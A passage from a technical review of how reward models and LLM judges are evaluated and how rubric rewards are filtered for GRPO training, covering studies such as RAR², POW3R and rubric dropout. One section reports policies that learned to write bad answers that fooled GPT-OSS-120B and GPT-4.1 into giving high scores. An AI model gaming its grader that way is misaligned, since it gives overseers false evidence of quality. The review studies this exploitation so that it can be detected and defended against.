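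The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned this by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to give scores close to GPT-OSS-120B's.

The researchers measured agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 test examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that Norman and colleagues used for repeated runs:

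$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between scores paired at random. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the two judges' scores would typically differ by about 1.3 points at an alpha of 0.86 and by about 1.2 points at an alpha of 0.89.

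The judges then served as graders in GRPO training of three small chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps. Both the training judge and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

| Judge used in training | Alpha with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell by the end |
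| Qwen3-8B, imitated reasoning, high effort | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell by the end |
| Qwen3-8B, imitated reasoning, medium effort | 0.860 | Between low and high effort |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without imitation | 0.860 | Fell by the end |
| Qwen3-4B, imitated reasoning, high effort | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, imitated reasoning, low effort | 0.799 | Fell more severely than at medium effort |

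Agreement did not predict which policies would do well. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did, yet its policies kept improving on GPT-OSS-120B's scores while the larger judge's policies collapsed. Three judges had the same alpha of 0.86, but the policies they trained turned out three different ways. Most policies ended up with nearly full marks from the judge that trained them, so the training reward did not show which policies were doing badly.

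Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented it. A KL penalty also failed to prevent it at any of four strengths.

Large differences in agreement were more informative. The low-effort judge had the lowest alpha in the table, averaged only 43 tokens of reasoning, and was among the judges whose policies collapsed. Medium effort averaged about 200 tokens and high effort about 980, and both agreement and the policies' scores rose with effort. Because agreement and the amount of reasoning rose together, this comparison can't show which of them helped the policies.

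Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two judges to reason without showing them GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter judge had an alpha of 0.851, less than 0.01 below that of the same-sized judge trained to imitate that reasoning, but the policies trained with it still collapsed, as they did with non-reasoning judges.

### Adding rubrics to a holistic judge

One of these experiments is directly relevant to rubric rewards. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the non-reasoning Qwen3-14B judge was given that rubric both during its own training and when grading responses to train policies. The judge still gave one overall score, as in the best variant of Gunjal and colleagues' method.

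Rubrics increased agreement with the reference, measured by alpha, from 0.417 to 0.609 for the original Qwen3-14B and from 0.878 to 0.897 for the fine-tuned version. The 0.897 was the highest alpha for any judge that scored one answer at a time, but the policies trained with that judge still collapsed, so closer agreement did not make it safe to optimize against.

A grader that checks each criterion separately might have done better, and the researchers tested rubrics with only one size of judge. Still, the result suggests that a rise in agreement is not enough to show that rubrics have improved a reward.

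### When the reference judge is wrong

Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers and found that the policies had learned to write bad answers that misled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, the judge they used for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, into giving high marks. In the training curves, scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. This jump, which a study that stopped after 100 steps would have missed, suggested that the policies had discovered a new way to earn reward.

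The policy based on Llama-3.1-8B looked excellent on its Arena-Hard score alone. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of the far more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, just below OpenAI's o3. The policies based on Qwen models did not score this high on the benchmark.

The experiment therefore shows only that reasoning judges train policies that GPT-OSS-120B rates highly, not that they train better policies. The non-reasoning judges probably had weaknesses that GPT-OSS-120B did not share, so it marked down the answers that exploited them. Judges that had imitated its reasoning probably picked up its weaknesses too, and it could not penalize answers that exploited those. Closer agreement with a reference can therefore hide such exploitation without preventing it.

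The 2023 survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gave a general warning that failures in training and evaluation will be correlated if both depend on the same signal.

A second judge helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first judge's. Arena-Hard used another model, other prompts and a different form of grading, and the deception still worked. But OpenAI developed both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, so judges from other developers might not have given the same marks. The reference panel of Mahmoud and colleagues offers more protection because its three models come from three developers, but nobody has tested it against policies trained in this way. Instructions are a weak defense, since the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B already told it to look for answers written to win high scores, and several stronger versions also failed. Reading a sample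 of answers exposed the deception, since the same pattern appeared in all 100 that the researchers inspected.

### Accuracy and regret in reward models

Research on reward models had already shown that accuracy predicts policy quality only loosely. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B after reversing different shares of the preference labels. They treated each model as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a policy for the substitute and measured its gain in true reward as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the true reward directly.

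Accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.64 under PPO training. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 57% of the variation with best-of-$n$ and 41% with PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

They also worked out what the relationship should be if a reward model's errors were the independent, bell-curved noise that Gao and colleagues considered. Their equations simplify to

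$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $s$ is the share of any gain in the proxy reward that is real. An accuracy of 75% would make half of the gain real, and an accuracy of 90% would make about 90% of it real. If this held in practice, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know. The measured results included reward models that departed from the curve, and in some pairs the true reward fell as optimization continued, which such noise cannot cause.

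*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on learned preferences. Independent, highly accurate models evaluated the policies, and the paper attributes the result to steadier training under moderately accurate rewards. Training can also be slow under an accurate reward that barely separates the policy's answers, as the experiments on reward variance showed, so the result does not imply that errors are desirable in themselves.

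### Human votes on the trained policies

Both studies relied on models to measure the policies, whereas Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each one score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They built preference pairs from each reward model's scores and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them with DPO, which produced nine policies. They put these policies on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

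The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, which means the best would win about 56% of votes between the two. The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no visible improvement. One of those four was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model also trained a better policy (1204) than its 20-billion-parameter version (1173).

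Among these reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to train worse policies. Frick and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' scores. The best predictor of a policy's score was its reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of answers that people had voted on. How closely the reward model's overall ranking of 20 chatbots matched the ranking from those same votes had almost no correlation with the policy's score. Agreement on averages is evidently a poor guide to agreement on single answers, which training depends on.

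A reward model's scores in its weakest categories also predicted the policy's performance better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area. However, they tested only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.95, and they compared many measures before identifying the best. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, which gives a policy less opportunity to find a grader's mistakes.

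### Benchmarks designed to predict training

Two groups then tried to design better benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used mostly unpublished prompts from real users and asked graders to pick the one correct answer out of four. Guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the new benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-$n$ sampling.

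The benchmark's scores had a much weaker relationship with the results of PPO training. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. If a reward model and a policy came from different base models, training could go badly even when the reward model had a high score. Malik and colleagues warn against simply choosing the model at the top of their ranking.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 reward models for mathematics, where correct answers provide an objective standard. They defined a degree of overoptimization:

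$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^{k} |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{k} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the original policy, $f$ is the curve of true reward and $g$ is the curve of proxy reward, both measured with best-of-$n$ sampling up to a maximum distance $k$. If the two curves coincide, $\gamma$ is 0. $\gamma$ predicted the results of policies trained with PPO fairly well, with an $r^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.7. But measuring $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so the researchers looked for a benchmark that would predict it with less computation.

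They compared 16 designs. The table gives four of them, with results for one of the two policies they tested.

| Correct answers in the benchmark | Wrong answers in the benchmark | $r^2$ with overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.18 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
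| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

RewardBench uses the first design for mathematics. Its human solutions average 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written versions, and the wrong answers tend to be longer. A reward model can therefore score well by relying on length or style. Because the test items have this weakness, a low correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance doesn't always mean that reward model accuracy is unimportant.

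Kim and colleagues also found a limit to their approach, which is that a benchmark that tracks overoptimization more closely does not necessarily predict PPO results better. The benchmark that best predicted PPO results had an $r^2$ above 0.83 with them. Another tracked overoptimization more closely, with an $r^2$ of nearly 0.9, but its $r^2$ with PPO results was only 0.74. They therefore recommend $\gamma$ as a diagnostic tool, not as a target in itself.

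### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at the reasons judges give. They first compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train the same Qwen3-8B policy, and the training reward rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

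The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices and Qwen3-14B for 40%. For example, a judge might correctly choose a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

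Across the judges used to train policies, a judge's accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the average score of the policy trained on it, while the share of items the judge got right for sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

This contrast depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. Across the other six judges with published scores, the correlation is between 0.65 and 0.81 for accuracy and between 0.81 and 0.92 for sound reasons. Sound reasons still predict better, but accuracy is no longer a poor predictor. RRM-32B remains an important counterexample, because a developer relying on benchmarks would have had no reason to reject it.

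The training results support the same conclusion more directly. Rewarding an 8-billion-parameter judge only for correct choices raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it scored 57.6, compared with 58.1 for the policy trained with the original judge. Rewarding the judge for sound reasons as well gave almost the same accuracy (89.8%) but a higher policy score (59.7). With 14-billion-parameter judges, the corresponding policy scores were 59.1, 59.4 and 61.7.

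Gemini 3 Pro served as the standard of truth here, as GPT-OSS-120B did in the Meta and Yale study. It wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges against them, although the researchers also compared its checks with human ones. By its standard, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsound reasons for 38% of its correct choices on HelpSteer3. A judge that learns to reproduce such reasons may agree closely with GPT-OSS-120B and still be easy to exploit.

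In 2026, Shang and colleagues changed the accuracy measure to give less weight to ranking errors that should do little harm in training. The new measure usually predicted policy performance better across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether graders can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores are more closely linked to both best-of-$n$ and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes the relationship between accuracy and policy performance as poorly understood.

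### Why the correlations differ

| Study | Measure of the grader | How the researchers used the grader | Correlation with policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy on RewardBench | Best-of-$n$ | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy on RewardBench | PPO | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | Their benchmark, based partly on human votes | DPO | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-$n$ | 0.87 |
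| Kim and colleagues | Best of 16 benchmark designs, mathematics | PPO | above 0.91 |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The figure for Kim and colleagues is the square root of their $r^2$. It is the highest of 16 and comes from a task with objectively correct answers, so it probably overstates how useful a benchmark is for open-ended writing.

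Some of the spread comes from how developers use the grader. Best-of-$n$ sampling gives a grader almost the same task as RewardBench 2, which has it choose among four answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to produce answers unlike any in the benchmark. The policies that deceived GPT-OSS-120B are an extreme case.

It also matters which answers the benchmark contains. Razin and colleagues argue that accuracy on other models' answers can mislead, because in training the grader scores only the current policy's answers. Wen and colleagues tested answers from the policy's own starting model and found less benefit than expected. These answers gave a correlation of 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for answers from three other models, but for best-of-$n$ they gave the lowest correlation of the four. The starting model's answers may soon stop resembling those of the trained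 policy. Kim and colleagues got their best results with answers from a mixture of models, which cover a wider range.

The quality of the answers had a clearer effect. For best-of-$n$, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the benchmark compared middling answers with poor ones; for PPO, it did so when the comparison was between excellent and middling answers. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy toward answers that rank near the top. This fits the theory in *Chasing the Tail*, in which Zhang and colleagues showed that errors among the best answers do the most damage.

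Model family complicates any single ranking of graders. A benchmark gives a reward model one score, but the experiments by Malik and colleagues suggest that its usefulness depends on the policy it trains. A policy can still learn from a grader from a different family, since the Qwen3 judges in the Meta and Yale study had a strong effect on a Llama policy.

Finally, correlations shrink when the graders are nearly equal in accuracy. Wen and colleagues deliberately created reward models of varying quality, while Frick and colleagues selected only strong ones, and Lai and colleagues tested judges that all scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. Within a narrow range, differences in which mistakes a policy can exploit easily outweigh small differences in accuracy. The same was true of the stronger rubric graders.

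## Experiments that filter rubric rewards for consistency

Filtering verdicts tests the effect of consistency more cleanly than swapping graders, which also changes many other things. A filter keeps the same grader and rubric and removes only the verdicts that the grader changes when it grades again or that a second judge disagrees with. Two filtering methods from late 2026 train better policies, and they are the best evidence that consistency is worth selecting for.

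### How RAR² decides which criteria to keep

If a grader judges each answer only once, a difference between verdicts may be real or due to chance. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tencent's Hunyuan team and three universities, separates the two by grading every answer several times.

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the grader judges each answer on each criterion five times.
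2. For each criterion, a statistical model splits the variation in verdicts into stable differences between answers and noise within answers.
3. If the noise probably outweighs the differences, the filter drops the criterion for the whole group of answers.
4. The remaining criteria keep their weights, and the reward is the weighted average of their mean verdicts.

Let $q$ be the probability that the grader marks a criterion as met in a given answer. The variance of a single verdict $v$ then has two parts:

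$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{\sigma_B^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\sigma_W^2}$$

The first part, $\sigma_B^2$, comes from differences between answers, and the second, $\sigma_W^2$, from the grader changing its verdict on the same answer. Averaging $K$ verdicts divides the second part by $K$, so the reliability of the averaged verdict is

$$\rho_K = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/K}$$

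Suppose a grader judges the four bicarbonate answers five times each on two criteria. The table gives the number of "met" verdicts.

| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Is practical for a busy doctor | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

An answer with $n$ "met" verdicts out of $K$ gives a noise estimate of $n(K-n)/(K(K-1))$. For the second criterion, this is 0.3 for the answers with two or three "met" verdicts and 0.2 for the one with four, so the average is 0.275. Noise alone would give averages of five verdicts a variance of 0.275/5 = 0.055. The actual averages (0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4) have a variance of only 0.037, so there is no sign of a stable difference between the answers and the estimated reliability is zero. The same calculation gives a reliability of 0.96 for the first criterion.

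Both criteria received 11 "met" verdicts out of 20. With one verdict per answer, the second criterion would still appear to separate the answers about 89% of the time.

Estimates from a few answers are rough and often zero by chance. Yin and colleagues therefore use a Beta–Binomial model, which assumes the answers' pass probabilities follow a beta distribution. Its main parameter, $\phi$, is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts $\phi$ into $\rho_K$. They start from a prior that favors low $\phi$, update it with the counts, and compute the probability that $\rho_K$ is at least 0.5. The filter keeps a criterion if that probability is at least 0.55.

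With five verdicts per answer, the prior alone gives a probability of 0.48. The counts in the table raise it to about 0.96 for the first criterion and lower it to about 0.23 for the second, so the filter would keep the first and drop the second.

The filter keeps a criterion if there is too little evidence to judge it or if its weight is at least 8. If the filter would otherwise drop every criterion, it keeps the whole rubric. The final evaluation always uses every criterion.

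### What the filter gained

Yin and colleagues trained two Qwen3 policies with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader and tested them on HealthBench, PRBench (finance and law tasks) and a third set of professional tasks. The table shows results for the smaller policy, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs.

| Criteria used in the reward | HealthBench | PRBench, standard | PRBench, hard |
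|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.2 | 39.6 | 18.7 |
| Random removal | 43.1 | 38.9 | 12.3 |
| Filter with the rough estimates | 48.7 | 42.6 | 20.4 |
| Filter with the Beta–Binomial model | 49.7 | 43.0 | 20.8 |

The 30-billion-parameter policy improved from 69.7 to 74.3 on HealthBench. The unfiltered baseline also averaged five verdicts per criterion, so averaging cannot explain these gains. The gains were largest when the training grader used little reasoning and probably made noisier judgments. Five verdicts per answer gave most of the benefit, and seven gave slightly worse results in three of four settings.

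Random removal is an imperfect control. It removed a fixed set of criteria from each prompt before training, so the policy never learned from them, whereas RAR² filters the criteria again each time a prompt comes up. Part of the drop from 46.2 to 43.1 may come from this permanent removal.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.40, the filter removed 1.6% of HealthBench criteria and the policy scored 46.7. At 0.55, the policy scored 49.7. At the stricter threshold of 0.70, the filter removed 25.8% of criteria and the score fell to 44.6, below the unfiltered baseline. The researchers divided their data only into training and test prompts, so the test scores may have influenced the choice of 0.55.

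The paper classes a HealthBench criterion as unstable if the grader contradicts itself on more than about a quarter of the answers, and more than 40% of the criteria are unstable by this definition. Even the 0.70 threshold removed only 25.8% of criteria, so the looser 0.55 threshold must leave many unstable ones in the reward. A noisy criterion can still be useful if it separates the answers widely enough.

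### Same grader, different evidence

GPT-OSS-120B also graded the tests, so the filtered policies may have scored higher partly because they learned its fixed biases better.

A blind comparison by human experts addresses much of this objection. For each of 100 held-out questions per benchmark, the experts saw one answer from the filtered 4B policy and one from the unfiltered policy, in random order and without labels or rubric scores. They preferred the filtered policy's answer 72 times to 9 on HealthBench, with 19 ties, and 79 times to 18 on PRBench, with 3 ties. Margins this wide are unlikely to come from the choice of questions. But they are surprisingly wide for a gain of three or four points in rubric score, and no other team has repeated the comparison yet.

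The paper also reports that RAR²'s training signal agrees with experts more than 95% of the time. On PRBench with GPT-OSS-120B, agreement is 95.9% with the filter and 72.2% without it. These figures are not comparable because the experts had different options in each case. For the baseline, they could label a criterion only as met or not met. For RAR², they could also choose "drop", and a dropped verdict counted as correct if they had chosen the same.

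Another problem with the comparison is that the filter cannot explain the rise in correct verdicts, because it only removes verdicts. Correct "met" verdicts rose from 23.9% to 26.8% of all the items checked, and correct "not met" verdicts rose from 48.3% to 55.4%. The experts' labels also varied with the grader under test, although the answers and criteria were the same. Something besides the filter must have changed between the two comparisons, so the blind preferences are much better evidence.

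### More stable verdicts that are less accurate

The simplest way to make a grader give the same verdict each time is greedy decoding (temperature 0). Yin and colleagues found that this can make verdicts more stable, but it lowered agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with sampling at high reasoning effort. If the greedy grader also reasoned less, that may account for part of the loss. Either way, a developer who chose the more repeatable setting would have gotten worse verdicts.

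Some verdicts still vary under greedy decoding, and *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, removes criteria whose verdicts change across three greedy runs of GPT-4.1.

Newer judges also vary. Yin and colleagues had three recent models grade the same 100 PRBench answers four times.

| Judge | Average standard deviation of an answer's score | Answers with the same score all four times |
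|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.5 points | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.1 points | 62% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.4 points | 40% |

These figures understate how consistent the judges are on individual criteria, because a single changed verdict is enough to change the total. If a judge's repeated verdicts all agreed 98% of the time on each of 15 criteria, and the verdicts varied independently across criteria, its totals would all match only about three times out of four. Filtering for noise may therefore bring smaller gains as graders improve.

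### Selecting for discrimination alone

RAR² selects for two properties at once, since a criterion needs both stable verdicts and differences between answers. POW3R, a method that Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, developed at Scale AI, selects only for the second. It multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor that moves gradually towards

$$\hat\alpha = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{s}{\bar s},\; 0.67,\; 1.5\right)$$

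where $s$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts across the policy's answers, $\bar s$ is the average for criteria of the same category, and "clip" keeps the result between 0.67 and 1.5. A criterion that every answer meets ends up with two thirds of its original weight. One that separates the answers unusually well can gain half as much again.

Qwen3-4B scored 28.0 on the hard part of HealthBench before training. Training with fixed weights raised this to 29.6, balancing the categories raised it to 30.5, and adding POW3R's factors raised it to 32.7. The factors added 0.8 and 1.0 points on the other two policies. GPT-5.4-nano graded the training, and GPT-5.4-mini, a model of a different size from the same family, graded the test.

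POW3R uses only one verdict per answer, so it cannot distinguish noise from real differences. The two criteria in the table of verdict counts have the same total variance and would receive the same factor on average, although one is pure noise. Tyagi and colleagues also acknowledge that any consistent bias in the verdicts affects how POW3R assigns weight.

In Yin and colleagues' comparison, POW3R achieved about half of RAR²'s average gain at both policy sizes. The other half is a rough estimate of what selecting for stability adds, though it too was measured with the training grader.

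POW3R did worse than ordinary weights under an outside judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score it on HealthBench's hard prompts. Late in training, the policy with POW3R scored 27.0 and the policy with ordinary weights scored 28.2. Both had peaked at about the same level, but the POW3R policy then declined more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria with the most varied verdicts may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit. Tyagi co-authored both this paper and the POW3R paper, so the unfavorable result does not come from a rival team.

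The paper's own remedy, dropout, makes the reward less consistent. At each training step, it ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, the same ones for every answer to a prompt, so the same answer can earn different rewards at different steps. With about half the criteria missing, Claude's late-training score rose from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science, while the full-rubric training score barely changed. The policies reached similar peaks with and without dropout, and the benefit came from a slower decline afterwards. Each condition had only one run, but the pattern held in both fields for most combinations of policy size and dropout rate.

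This result is compatible with RAR², because random noise in verdicts obscures which answer is better, whereas dropout changes which criteria count but still compares all the answers on the same ones. The result does show that making a reward less repeatable can lead to a better policy. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors in these runs gave undeserved credit, and a filter based on repeated verdicts would miss any error that GPT-4o-mini made every time.

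### Dropping answers on which two judges disagree

A second judge can catch some errors that the first one repeats. In *Judging the Judges*, after their five single-judge runs, Liu and colleagues trained policies with pairs of judges, using a two-part method called RaRE.

The first weights each judge by its confidence. A judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers use the probability it gives each rating to calculate an average rating $E$, a variance $V$ and a confidence of $1/(1+V)$. Suppose one judge puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on 5, while the other is split evenly between 2 and 4. Their average ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, and their confidences are 0.92 and 0.50. The weighted rating is 3.7, compared with 3.55 for a plain average.

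The second part removes answers on which the judges strongly disagree. In the medical runs, if the two ratings were more than 1.2 points apart, the answer received the average reward of the others in its group, which made its advantage zero.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
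| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

The policy trained on the plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's grades scored between the policies trained on either judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). Dropping cases where the judges disagreed improved results for both pairs of judges.

GPT-4o-mini graded this test, and GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not used as a judge in training, then regraded it. The full method, which had the best result, still beat the best single-judge policy after regrading, with 35.5 out of 100 compared with 33.2. The gain for the other pair of judges, Gemini and DeepSeek, disappeared. Their policy with the filter scored 32.2, below the policy trained on DeepSeek alone.

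The filter seems to need the confidence weights as well. Filtering the DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini pair with a plain average gave only 0.295. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the whole reward and DeepSeek only detected disagreements, the score was 34.2, barely above the 33.9 for GPT-4o-mini alone.

Scores also varied with the amount of filtering. On a 1,000-prompt test, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 without a filter, 0.273 when the filter dropped 2% of answers, 0.330 at about 5%, 0.301 at 9%, and 0.251 at 14%, which was below the untrained model's 0.266. Chance differences between training runs probably account for much of this pattern, because removing only 2% of answers should hardly lower the score by four points.

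On science questions, the best setting dropped about 24% of answers. The resulting policies averaged 41.2% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge, but the difference was not statistically significant over five runs.

Two simpler ways of using confidence scored below the untrained model. Weighting each judge by the probability of its most likely rating gave 0.214, and using only the more confident judge's rating gave 0.198. A judge that puts nearly all its probability on one rating will almost always repeat that rating, so the second method amounts to trusting whichever judge is more consistent on each answer. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 to the answer about overriding a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, which means it put at least 99% of its probability on 5 even though the answer contradicted the rubric.

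Each of these two scores comes from a single run on a test that cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. The same limit lowered the score of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, so long answers may explain part of the failure.

Filtering out answers on which judges disagree can discard correct scores along with wrong ones. In one case, a rubric required the answer to name the hormone motilin and to mention a pattern of gut contractions called the migrating motor complex. The policy named the hormone but not the complex. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.00 and DeepSeek 2.63. DeepSeek was right to give the lower score, but the filter discarded both scores. Liu and colleagues warn that the filter could also remove answers in which only one judge detects a safety problem. They tried to recover training signal from the dropped answers, without success.

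*Open Rubric System* (2026) applies a similar rule to a single judge that compares answers in pairs. If swapping the order of the answers reverses the verdict, the pair counts as a tie. Ties were much more common in training than on benchmarks, because answers from one policy resemble each other. Such filters therefore remove the most information when the differences between answers are smallest.

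### Changing how the judge gives its verdict

Developers can also change a judge's consistency by changing its output format. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the judge and rubric fixed and varied the format. They trained two small Qwen policies and scored the results with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge than those used in training.

One experiment compared marking each criterion true or false with rating it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, training on ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, by 1.1 points on average. Ratings were usually more repeatable by the paper's measures, but with this judge they matched the majority vote of three stronger models less often. Repeat consistency was therefore a better guide to the training results than accuracy in this case. But ratings also produced fewer ties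 between answers, which may be the real reason they worked better.

In a second comparison, by contrast, the most repeatable judge was one that gave only a verdict, but it trained the best policy in just 3 of 16 settings. A judge that gave a verdict and then explained it trained the best policy in 12. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

### Hard but important criteria

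Filters could also remove the criteria that a policy most needs to learn. During medical training in *RuACT* (2026), no answer in the group met the criterion in 25% of cases, and every answer met it in another 36%. In both situations, the criterion gives GRPO no training signal, however it is weighted.

RAR² is fairly safe in this respect. Its test does not depend on how often answers meet a criterion, so it can keep a criterion that only one answer fails, provided the grader fails that answer every time. Criteria that are hard to judge, such as whether the advice is sound, are at greater risk. If their weight is below 8, the filter may drop them because the grader scores them inconsistently, even though two physicians would agree on them. Yin and colleagues report results by field and difficulty but not by type of criterion, so it is unclear how often this happens.

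Selecting rubrics for agreement with each other can cause a similar loss. *EvoRubric* (2026) favors new sets of criteria that distinguish between the policy's current answers and score them much as other sets do. Favoring agreement helps exclude eccentric criteria, but it also makes the method less likely to choose a set that catches a fault the others miss.

A method that favors informative criteria can still improve performance on hard ones. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* estimates how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones, then infers an answer's quality from its whole pattern of verdicts. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this method improved scores by 1.7 points overall and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, with one training run per condition. But it assumes that all the criteria in a rubric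 measure a single quality. A criterion that measures something separate, such as safety in an otherwise factual rubric, could look uninformative and lose influence.

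## Specific and broad criteria: effects on agreement, coverage and the trained policy

Filtering can remove a criterion that is hard to judge. Rubric writers can also leave it out from the start or replace it with narrower criteria that graders find easier to apply. Grader agreement will probably rise, but the policy then learns a different definition of a good answer.

### One criterion rewritten as three

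Suppose the rubric for the bicarbonate question includes the criterion "the treatment plan is safe for this patient". Two physicians apply it to 100 answers and agree on 75. The rubric's author then replaces it with three narrower criteria: the answer limits the first dose to about 150 mEq, says to repeat the blood test before giving more, and warns that the treatment can lower potassium. The physicians now agree on 95 answers for each criterion. If each physician passes half the answers on every criterion, kappa rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

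However, the narrow criteria reduce coverage. Suppose 50 of the 100 answers are unsafe. Forty of those fail at least one of the three criteria, and the other ten have a different fault, such as giving the drug through the same line as calcium, where the two can form solid particles. At the start, the three criteria catch 80% of the unsafe answers. If the policy learns to meet all three, they catch none, and any remaining unsafe answer gets full marks. By then the physicians would agree on almost every verdict. The narrow criteria can also fail a safe plan that uses a different treatment, such as dialysis.

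These numbers are invented, but test designers face the same trade-off between breadth and precision. The effect of this trade-off on training depends on how much of a response's quality a real rubric fails to measure.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

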